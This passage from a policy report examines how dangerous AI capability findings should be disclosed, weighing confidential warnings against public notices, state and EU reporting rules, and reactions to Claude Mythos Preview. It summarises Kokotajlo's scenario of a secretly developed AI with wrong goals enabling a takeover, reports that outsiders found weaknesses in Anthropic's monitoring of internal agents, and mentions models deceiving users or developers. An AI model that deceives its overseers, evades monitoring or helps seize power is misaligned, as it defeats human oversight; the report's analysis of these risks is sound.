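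Under one proposal, people who find dangerous AI capabilities, such as developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers and government testers, would report them to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would decide which reports matter and send them to defenders who can respond. For a cyber capability, these might be the agencies that protect power and water supplies. For a biological one, they might include health officials and DNA companies. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* suggests giving the coordinator's job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports.

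O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that discovers, partway through training a model, that the model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result and tells the National Security Council, while the company strengthens its own security. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find such flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country develops a similar model, attacks, and achieves very little.

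The time an open-weight model takes to follow makes a large difference. Going by AISI's figures for cyber abilities, it might follow six months after the company released its own model, rather than a year. If the company gave warning two months before release, defenders would have eight months. They would finish if repairs took four months, but would fall two months short if repairs took ten.

O'Brien and colleagues say their scheme works only if, until defenders are ready, attackers either don't know the capability is available or can't get access to a model that has it. A public announcement informs attackers of the capability but leaves the barrier to access in place, at least for a while. Publicity is therefore less dangerous when the developer guards the model well and no rival is close to matching it. Once attackers can download a similar model, victims are protected only as long as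 attackers don't know what it can do, and advertisements for the model may reveal that.

Earlier reporting would give defenders more time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposes that developers share early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they notice them, before the model is released and well before the capability reaches an alarming level. But some early signs will not develop into a real danger, and a water company that has paid for urgent repairs after two false alarms may ignore the next warning.

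Exaggeration causes the same trouble. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two developers that can share private evidence of danger with each other. If one selects its evidence to make the danger look worse, the other has less reason to believe it. The model covers only rival developers, but defenders who spend money acting on warnings would presumably become suspicious too. They would trust warnings more from an evaluator who also published reassuring results.

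The scheme also depends on agreement about what to report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies worried about liability might send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others might not report at all because they were unsure of legal protection. O'Brien and colleagues also found that no agency was clearly responsible for responding to some risks, such as a model that deceives its users. Their scheme built on reporting requirements in an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

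### Where the comparison with software fails

The maker of a program can usually repair a flaw in it, but no company could release a single patch for all the weaknesses that let an AI model break into networks. In the mock attack at the start of this reference, the model stole passwords and moved from machine to machine. A real attacker could do that through outdated programs, careless settings and reused passwords, which differ from one organisation to the next.

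The model's developer can make it refuse such requests, but that does nothing about a rival's model or a stolen copy. A 90-day deadline is also much less effective here, because no single developer is responsible for meeting it and it would be hard to define what meeting it requires.

Coordinated disclosure still suits the individual flaws that a model discovers. The model's developer can report each flaw to the software's maker, or let selected defenders use the model to search their own products, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But a capable model may find flaws much faster than people can patch them. Mitra and Ransbotham's results suggest that early publicity does the most damage then, because security staff are already busy. Aspen Digital likewise warns that releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them raises the eventual cost. It wants developers to publish rules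 on who may have early access, so that the choice does not depend on private relationships.

Confidential warnings are unlikely to reach small organisations. Hospitals, town water suppliers and family businesses all have networks to protect, but many have no security specialist to brief. There are also too many of them to keep a secret. If each person warned has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the warning, as in the earlier example, telling 10,000 people gives a 57% chance of a leak within a month. After a leak, attackers would probably hear about the capability before most of the organisations that had not yet been warned.

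For defenders like these, a public warning may be the only kind that works, and it can be short. The hospital needs to know that it should install updates within days, keep offline copies of its records and stop relying on passwords alone. It can do this without knowing how the developer trained the model or which test tasks the model passed. The software makers need much more detail, but there are few enough of them to tell in private.

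The finder can send different messages to different defenders, as Wittmann and colleagues did when they gave screening companies data that they left out of their published paper. The public message still shows that the capability is feasible, and rivals may respond to that. But it leaves out most of what would help them copy the capability, and attackers who read it also learn that their targets are preparing.

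Biology has fewer channels for even private warnings. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, notes that companies and governments have structures for sharing information about cyber attacks but no established equivalent for biological risks. An evaluator who found that a model could help design a new virus might struggle to find the right person to tell.

Defenses against a pathogen would also take longer to prepare. A hospital can install a software update overnight, but developing, testing and producing a vaccine can take years, and the public can do little in the meantime. If a few laboratories and health agencies can start that work after a confidential warning, a public announcement adds much less protection than it does for computer networks. That considerably strengthens the case for telling only those organizations at first, provided that they start the work.

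## Public checks on governments that are told in confidence

Officials who hear of a dangerous capability in confidence may start preparing vaccines or do nothing, and the public can't tell which. In 1941 the head of the American uranium committee simply filed away the British report on the atomic bomb. Officials may also act on a finding in ways that many citizens would oppose. If a model discovers thousands of software flaws, for example, an intelligence agency might ask the developer to leave some unreported so that its spies can use them.

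People can object to a government's neglect or misuse of a finding only if they know about the finding. Anyone weighing an announcement under Balance therefore has to count the loss of this public check as a disadvantage of telling only the government.

### Too few people to catch a mistake

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project argues against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. He uses AGI to mean an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

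1. The leaders of an AGI project keep it secret because they fear a public backlash, harder competition and a government order to stop.
2. A few dozen people then have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy. Only the company's leaders and some officials from the executive branch read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.
3. Few outside experts can correct them, because the White House sees every additional expert as a possible leak.
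4. Officials who know about the project come to see themselves as its protectors. A president who knew nothing might react to a whistleblower by closing the project. A president who has already agreed to keep it out of Chinese hands will think the whistleblower is a traitor.
5. The group probably ends up with an AI that has the wrong goals and believes that it has the right ones. If the AI does obey them, the same few people could use it to take over the government.

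Some of the questions these people would settle are political. Kokotajlo asks which military uses the company should allow, whether its press office may use the system against critics, and whom the AI should obey if the government and the company's leaders disagree.

Kokotajlo compares their position with that of the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists did some calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. They were right, which shows that a small, secret group can judge a grave risk correctly. But they could calculate from well-understood physics, and Kokotajlo points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will acquire in training.

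There is some evidence that outsiders catch problems that insiders miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways around unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. In both cases the outsiders worked in private, so the examples support giving more experts access but don't show that the public has to know.

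The fourth step is a prediction about how presidents behave, which Kokotajlo supports with reasoning but no precedent. The fifth step requires a system far more capable than one that takes over an undefended test network. For an ordinary dangerous-capability finding, the remaining worry is that the report's few readers will have an interest in continuing, and that nobody else will be able to tell them if they misread it.

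### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity, because someone would win the resulting race by neglecting safety or by using the AI to seize power. He changed his mind partly because he believes rivals will race at full effort anyway.

He also decided that he had been too simplistic in treating openness as a choice between publishing everything, including the model's weights, and the secrecy he now expects by default. A company can tell the public what its systems can do without giving terrorists a copy. He had also underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had hoped good people would reach AGI first, but he now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their position.

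He would start by asking chief executives to state publicly that developing AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments and regulation would then make the promise hard to break quietly. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would have to:

- publish its best internal results on all the important measures of capability
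- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally
- publish a safety case, which is a structured argument that its systems don't endanger the public, and invite comments on it
- let employees criticise the safety case publicly without asking for approval first.

Kokotajlo guesses that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for dangerous flaws. He is less confident in these particular measures than in his case against secrecy, and he accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. But he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate that danger, since China's government will probably know most of the information from spying.

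His measures carry different risks. Rivals can see from published scores how far behind they are, while a safety case gives them little help in building anything. Giving 10,000 researchers access is riskier, because some of them could use it for distillation. The alleged distillation campaigns against Claude used fraudulent accounts, so a company would have to vet the researchers carefully. Citizens could learn from the published scores alone that there was a decision to argue about.

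One respondent to the AI Futures Project essay doubts that the argument would change much. The respondent argues that if the developers inform the president, power passes to the president. If they tell everyone and try to let the public decide what the AI should value, the government may take control, or a flawed voting process may produce a nearly random result.

Kokotajlo concedes part of this. He expects the same small group to keep making the decisions, with a much wider range of people debating them. He claims that a group finds it harder to seize power when the rest of society knows what AI capabilities it has. That benefit is more modest than democratic control of AI, and it doesn't require inventing a better way to vote.

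### Secrets that the public knows about

Political theorists considered this problem long before AGI seemed close. *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, starts from the dilemma that citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, but some policies citizens would approve of stop working once everybody knows the details. For example, putting the details of an undercover investigation to a public vote would ruin it.

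Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy secret only if the decision to keep it secret is public. The public can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars, and under what rules, without learning which cars are unmarked. Similarly, a legislature could openly debate which AI findings companies should report in confidence, how long they should stay confidential and who checks. Officials who invent the rules privately after receiving an alarming report would fail Thompson's test, even if the rules were sensible.

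In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones by how much outsiders know about their existence. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are hiding something but not what it is. It is deep if a small group also hides the fact that it is hiding anything. Most secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know of the secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

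People can ask a minister about a shallow secret, request documents, campaign for an inquiry or vote against a government that refuses one. With a deep secret, nobody outside the group knows what to ask.

The network finding is a deep secret if the developer tells one agency and neither tells anyone else. It becomes a shallow secret if the developer publishes a short notice such as "In March, one of our models passed our threshold for attacking computer networks. We have told the government's cybersecurity agency and will publish a summary by June." The notice omits the training method, the score and the test tasks, but it lets a member of parliament ask the agency what it has done and a hospital ask whether it should prepare.

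Rivals can still learn from the notice that the capability is feasible, which is its drawback. A deep secret, one whose existence is also hidden, conceals even this unless spies discover it.

### A frightened public

Public knowledge could make a race worse if voters react to a frightening capability by demanding that their country get it first. After Sputnik, Americans worried publicly about falling behind, and politicians tried to sound more alarmed than their rivals about the missile gap.

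But secrecy helped that alarm last. President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, and he would not reveal the flights to make that case. The public heard Khrushchev's boast and leaked American estimates without the evidence against them.

Small groups that decide in secret also choose to race. In 1949 a panel of senior scientists advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. The government kept the debate largely secret, and President Truman overruled the panel before most Americans could take part. Officials responsible for national security would take the blame for losing a race, so they may well be more willing than voters to enter one.

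The public might also demand restraint. The secretive company leaders in Kokotajlo's argument fear this, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did when they hid the project from Congress. If these leaders are right, publicity is at least as likely to restrain a government as to push it into a race. But their fear is weak evidence, because public opinion can change quickly after an attack or a rival's success. A developer can reduce the danger of a race by saying what people should do about a finding and by not presenting it as a lead over another country.

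### Committees, courts and inspectors

Democracies have ways to check secret programmes without informing the public. Legislative committees hold closed hearings, judges with security clearance approve surveillance, and inspectors read classified files. A committee with good technical advisers could examine the network test far more closely than newspaper readers, without revealing anything to rivals.

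An American surveillance programme shows where such checks can fail. For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. A secret court repeatedly approved the programme from 2006, and Congress's intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on one of them, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but he couldn't tell them what that interpretation was.

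In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed to newspapers that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The congressional intelligence committees and the surveillance court had known the essential facts for years, but Congress ended the bulk collection only in 2015, after voters had learned them too.

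Courts are also limited because they usually act only when somebody sues, and nobody can sue over a decision they have never heard of. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the people who brought it could not show that the government had monitored them.

These checks would probably work better alongside a public notice. The committee would see the scores and methods, and the public would know that the committee had something to investigate. The committee's members would then find it harder to do nothing for years, and a member who disagreed with the majority could say so without revealing a secret.

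### What three sets of rules make public

California, New York and the European Union have written rules on what AI developers must report. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year.

These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, test for them and respond. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risks, the test results and the role of outside evaluators. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human supervision.

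Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Only staff who need the information may see the summary, and nobody can obtain it through a public records request.

The network finding, for example, would not count as a "critical safety incident", which companies must report within 15 days, because that term covers actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. If the company used the model internally, the finding might reach the state in the next quarterly summary. The public would learn of it only when the company released the model. Giving the model to selected businesses for their own use appears to count as a release, but giving it to evaluators does not.

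New York's rules are similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also gives the state more control over the confidential summaries, because a company needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

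The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter relies more on confidential reporting than on publication. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework includes estimates of when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far, and explains whether governments have a say in their decisions to develop or release models. The code also calls for public summaries, but only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

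| Information | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Risks of a released model | Public summary by the release date | Public summary by the release date | Report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | The report to the AI Office describes internal use |
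| Serious incidents | To the state within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Yearly report on incidents | To the governor and legislature from 2027 | To the governor and leaders of both parties from 2028 | Not specified |

California's law passes part of Thompson's test. Legislators voted openly to keep some reports confidential and explained, as the state constitution required, that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public therefore knows that confidential summaries exist, which makes the system a shallow secret. An individual finding can still be a deep secret, because the public can't tell whether a particular summary describes a routine quarter or a model that can take over networks.

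Legislators may not learn what a government is told in confidence either. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, but that provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. New York's regulator can choose whether to send the summaries to other government bodies.

SB 53 is also of limited help in the situation that worries Kokotajlo most, a secret project that the federal government supports. The act excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. Its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they take concerns to certain managers or colleagues, California's attorney general or a federal authority. The rules have no provision for going to a newspaper. If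 federal officials are already partners in the project, the state's attorney general may be the only outsider on that list worth telling.

Even so, the three sets of rules spread knowledge beyond one company and one president. Officials in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels answer to different voters, and a White House would have difficulty persuading all of them to stay silent. The rules also increase the number of people who could leak a report.

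### Competitive pressure, item by item

Charnock and colleagues considered what companies should disclose about the models they use for their own important work, such as AI research, writing code and generating training data. For each kind of information, they compared the benefits of disclosing it with the risks, including encouraging competitors to go faster.

| Information | What competitors might gain | Suggested treatment |
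|---|---|---|
| How an internal model is related to released ones | Early news of a new training run | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
| The share of computing power that internal models use | A reason to speed up their own automated research | Publish a broad summary, or report it in confidence |
| The tasks that internal models do | New uses and working methods to copy | Publish a general description and give trusted outsiders the details |
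| How far internal models surpass released ones in areas such as cyberattacks | None named | Make this one of the first things to disclose |

The second row is Charnock and colleagues' clearest example of a disclosure that could accelerate a race. If a company suddenly moves half its chips from serving customers to automated AI research, competitors may conclude that such research has begun to produce results and move their own chips to it. They would therefore put the figures in confidential reports whenever even a summary would reveal too much.

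Their analysis of dangerous-capability findings, in the last row, is thin. They say that disclosing a gap between internal and released models brings significant benefits at little risk, mainly because company policies may already call for it. Such policies would mean that disclosure takes little extra work, but a competitor might still learn something from hearing that a company's internal model is far better at breaking into networks than anything on sale. Elsewhere they call the danger of intensifying a race minimal because transparency improves oversight, but better oversight is a benefit to weigh against the danger and doesn't show that the danger is small.

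Their other distinctions are more convincing. A change in computing power reveals a strategy, so a rival can respond to it. A company's list of forbidden uses, or its plan for dealing with a misbehaving model, helps the public judge whether the company is careful without helping a rival build anything. Such information can still do harm, because a company may use a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own, much as players in the simulated race copied an opponent's unsafe choices. But a company may also copy better practices, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

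Outsiders also need a way to check what companies report, since a company can understate a risk in a confidential report as easily as in a public one. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in 2026 for a joint assessment. An evaluator with such access could confirm that a published summary matches the confidential evidence.

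### The temptation not to look

A company that expects bad publicity from a test may decide not to run it. Charnock and colleagues raise this problem about public reports on how companies govern their internal models, and it applies at least as much to tests for dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a company thinks a test has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous capability. Finding it early would save the company 30 units of money in later damage, but publishing the finding would cost it 50 in lost customers and new regulation. On average, the test is worth 0.2 × (30 − 50) = −4, so the company skips it. If the company reports the finding only to a regulator, and the cost falls to 10, the test is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4, so the company runs it.

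This is a good argument for keeping some details confidential, but it depends on the company being free to choose whether to test. A law can require the test. In this example, an expected penalty of more than 4 for skipping it would be enough to make the company test, even if it had to publish the result. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which must cover how they test for dangerous capabilities. But companies write the frameworks themselves, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations.

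Lawmakers can also make honesty less risky for companies. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California and New York prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. If every large company has to publish which tests it ran and whether a model passed a threshold, a company that finds a problem also stands out less than it would if it were the only one reporting.

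### Notices, delays and redactions

Several kinds of disclosure can inform the public while withholding what would help rivals most. A threshold notice, like the one about the network finding above, works best on a fixed schedule, as would reports under a pacing agreement. If a company normally publishes a notice every quarter, a missing one gives legislators a reason to ask why.

Publishing later can remove much of the acceleration when a rival is close. In the earlier example, the rival needs three months once it hears the news, so an immediate announcement brings its success forward from month five to month three. If the company waits two months, the rival succeeds in month five whether or not the company announces.

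A short delay does much less against a distant rival. If the rival would need two years on its own but only three months after hearing the news, and the news would otherwise reach it in a year, it succeeds in month fifteen if nobody announces anything. An announcement today brings that forward to month three, and an announcement in two months brings it forward to month five. The two-month delay prevents only two months of a possible twelve-month acceleration, so for such a rival the announcement's content matters more than its timing.

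The delay must also end while the public can still influence what happens. A summary that appears after six months is of little use if the company has meanwhile used the model to build its successor, or a government has used it to attack another country. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, similarly warns that when companies withhold a model from the public but keep using it themselves, the gap between what insiders and everyone else can do grows, and society has less time to react. It tentatively advises against delaying a release without also slowing development and internal use.

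The essay concedes that an early release helps other developers automate their own research or copy the model, and calls this perhaps the biggest drawback. A delayed report on a finding avoids that drawback because it doesn't give anyone access to the model. But the advice still applies. Waiting three months to announce that a model can break into networks is easier to justify if the company restricts its own use of the model during those months than if it uses the model to develop the next one.

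Redacted summaries let the company publish on time while leaving out particular facts. SB 53 permits redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore usually know that something is missing, and investigators can later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

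A noticeable omission can help a rival too, as the sentence missing from the second version of the Smyth Report helped Soviet scientists. A company can avoid this by deciding what to leave out before it publishes anything, and by describing the omission broadly. "We have removed details of the test methods" reveals little, but a rival who reads "we have removed the training technique that caused the improvement" learns that there is one technique to look for.

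An agency that receives a confidential report will often prefer to keep it confidential, because the company then avoids criticism and the agency avoids having to explain what it has done. A rule could therefore set a publication date when the report arrives and let officials postpone it only by giving written reasons to someone outside the agency, such as a legislative committee that includes the opposition. Software researchers use publication deadlines to put similar pressure on companies that are slow to fix their products.

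## What followed the announcements of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said it did not plan to release the model to the public, and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and what others had fixed. Rivals, defenders and governments all reacted within weeks or months, so their reactions can be used to test each of the five premises, though nobody can know what they would have done if Anthropic had kept quiet.

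### What Anthropic told, and what it kept back

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own products before similar models became common. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

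On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits (working attacks) 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) later named this skill as one of the main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview.

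Carlini and colleagues also explained how they searched for flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. They assigned each copy of the model a different file to start from, taking the files most likely to have interesting bugs first, and used a final copy to check whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

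Shevlane and colleagues had advised the most caution with elicitation techniques that took creativity or expert knowledge to develop. This technique was simple, and Anthropic had already used it with earlier models, so describing it revealed little.

Anthropic did not publish the model's parameters or its training recipe. Carlini and colleagues also withheld the details of almost all the flaws, because the software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. For some of these flaws they published a hash, a short code computed from the report describing the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match. A match would prove that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is serious or that there are thousands more.

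The most useful detail in the post for a rival may have been that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to attack software. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. A company already improving its own coding models could expect the same result without starting a new project, so the news gave it less reason to change its plans, though it did give it a reason to test its existing models.

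Some competitors also knew about Mythos Preview before the public did. Google, which develops its own leading models, was one of the partners, and Anthropic said that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to tell other developers about dangerous capabilities would also inform competitors, but in this case a competitor got to use the model as well.

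### Marketing, or a real advance?

How much people learned from the announcement depended on whether they believed it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie complained in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had published selected successes and too little else. They particularly wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms. Expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that figure doesn't show how often it flagged sound code. If only one report in ten were real, a thousand real flaws would come with nine thousand false reports, and someone skilled would have to sort through them all.

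Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They thought the model would do worst on unusual software, such as that in medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness, but the 50 chosen organisations might lack the expertise to check such software. They still saw Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a sign that the company took the danger seriously.

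The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic claimed. He also passed on a friend's argument that outsiders can't tell a justified warning from fear used as advertising, so governments need to oversee these releases. Anthropic did have a commercial interest, since its partners would have to pay for the model once their credits ran out. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, was more inclined to accept the company's reasons.

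AISI provided some of the missing evidence by testing Mythos Preview on its simulated 32-step network attack, The Last Ones, and on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower completed |
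|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, tested in April | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | None |

Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise ranking. If two equally able models completed the attack nine times between them in 20 attempts, chance would split the successes 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is further evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office-network part of that simulation, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

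AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than either trend predicted. But none of AISI's simulated networks had active defenders, so critics could still doubt that the results applied to a well-run bank.

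In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the public evidence, including about fifteen sets of tests. It estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview.

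The tests mostly measured exploit development. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. The security company Aisle claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already described may be easier than finding it in a large program, but the result still suggests that parts of the announcement were not new to specialists.

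The public would learn a good deal from the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie wanted, while rivals would learn little. But more independent testing has a drawback under the News premise, because rivals can ignore a boast more easily than a confirmed result. AISI's report may have convinced companies or governments that had thought Anthropic's post was advertising.

### OpenAI's quick reply

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, which was too little time to plan and train such a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, Altman had told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, which seems to have been GPT-5.5. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Altman expected to have the model in "a few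 weeks". This news appeared in late March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic's announcement, then, could only have changed the release date. If "a few weeks" meant as many as eight, counted from 24 March, OpenAI would have released the model by 19 May anyway. The announcement therefore brought the release forward by at most 26 days, and quite possibly not at all. OpenAI, the closest rival, was about to have a comparable model whether or not anyone told it that one was possible.

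A company can change its marketing and access rules much faster than its models. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that it would open its programme for security professionals to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The most trusted users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse programs without their source code. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this in effect a direct response to Project Glasswing.

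The programme itself dated from February, and OpenAI said it was preparing for stronger models in the next few months. But OpenAI also argued in the post that it was not "practical or appropriate" to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, which reads like an answer to Anthropic, which had chosen about 50 organisations itself. Anthropic's announcement probably affected at least the timing and tone of the post.

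This sort of competition has mixed effects on safety. Thousands of defenders got tools that only large companies might otherwise have had, but each of them could also misuse the tools or lose a password. Outsiders had gained access even to Mythos Preview, which far fewer people were allowed to use. OpenAI checked users' identities and started with a limited group for GPT-5.4-Cyber. There is no public evidence that it skipped tests of either model to respond to Anthropic, the response that writers on AI races fear most.

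Decisions about training runs, budgets and research staff take longer, and their results appear months later. By early October, no public evidence had emerged that a leading American developer had started a training run or raised its spending because of Mythos Preview. Such evidence would be hard to find, because these companies were already spending as fast as they could build data centres and would have had no reason to announce that they had moved researchers to cyber work.

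### China

The clearest public reaction came from 360 Security Technology, a large Chinese cybersecurity company. On 24 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, its founder Zhou Hongyi presented a tool for finding software flaws that he called "China's version of Mythos", along with a second tool for defence. The company said the first tool had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them (The Straits Times, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Reuters could not verify the figures.

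Zhou said openly that he was responding to Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China couldn't leave in American hands alone. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him as arguing that nuclear war never came because both sides had the bomb, and that China needed an equivalent deterrent in cyberspace. News and Response seem to hold for him, although he sells security software and so has commercial reasons to make the threat sound large.

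It is much less certain that the announcements led to new capability. Zhou estimated that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. His company tried to compensate by combining existing models with security expertise and automated tools. A firm can put together roughly that much in eleven weeks, and his company may already have had much of it. Without independent tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the product comes close to Mythos Preview.

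Training a comparable model would be a bigger step. Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, expected a Chinese model of the Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027, or within about nine months of the announcement. It is hard to tell whether that would be unusually fast. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so nine months looks slow. But if Epoch AI is right that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, Chinese developers who stayed four to seven months behind the trend would need 11 to 14 months to match it. Tang's forecast would then mean they were catching up by at least two months. The announcement might explain his forecast, but so might better chips, distillation or confidence in his own company.

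ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and elite state universities also responding by building AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack. In the weeks before Trump's May summit with Xi Jinping, OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* cited unnamed sources saying that officials in Beijing worried about American models' cyber abilities. There is no public sign of a crash programme like the one Stalin ordered after Hiroshima, though the Chinese government would be unlikely to publicize one.

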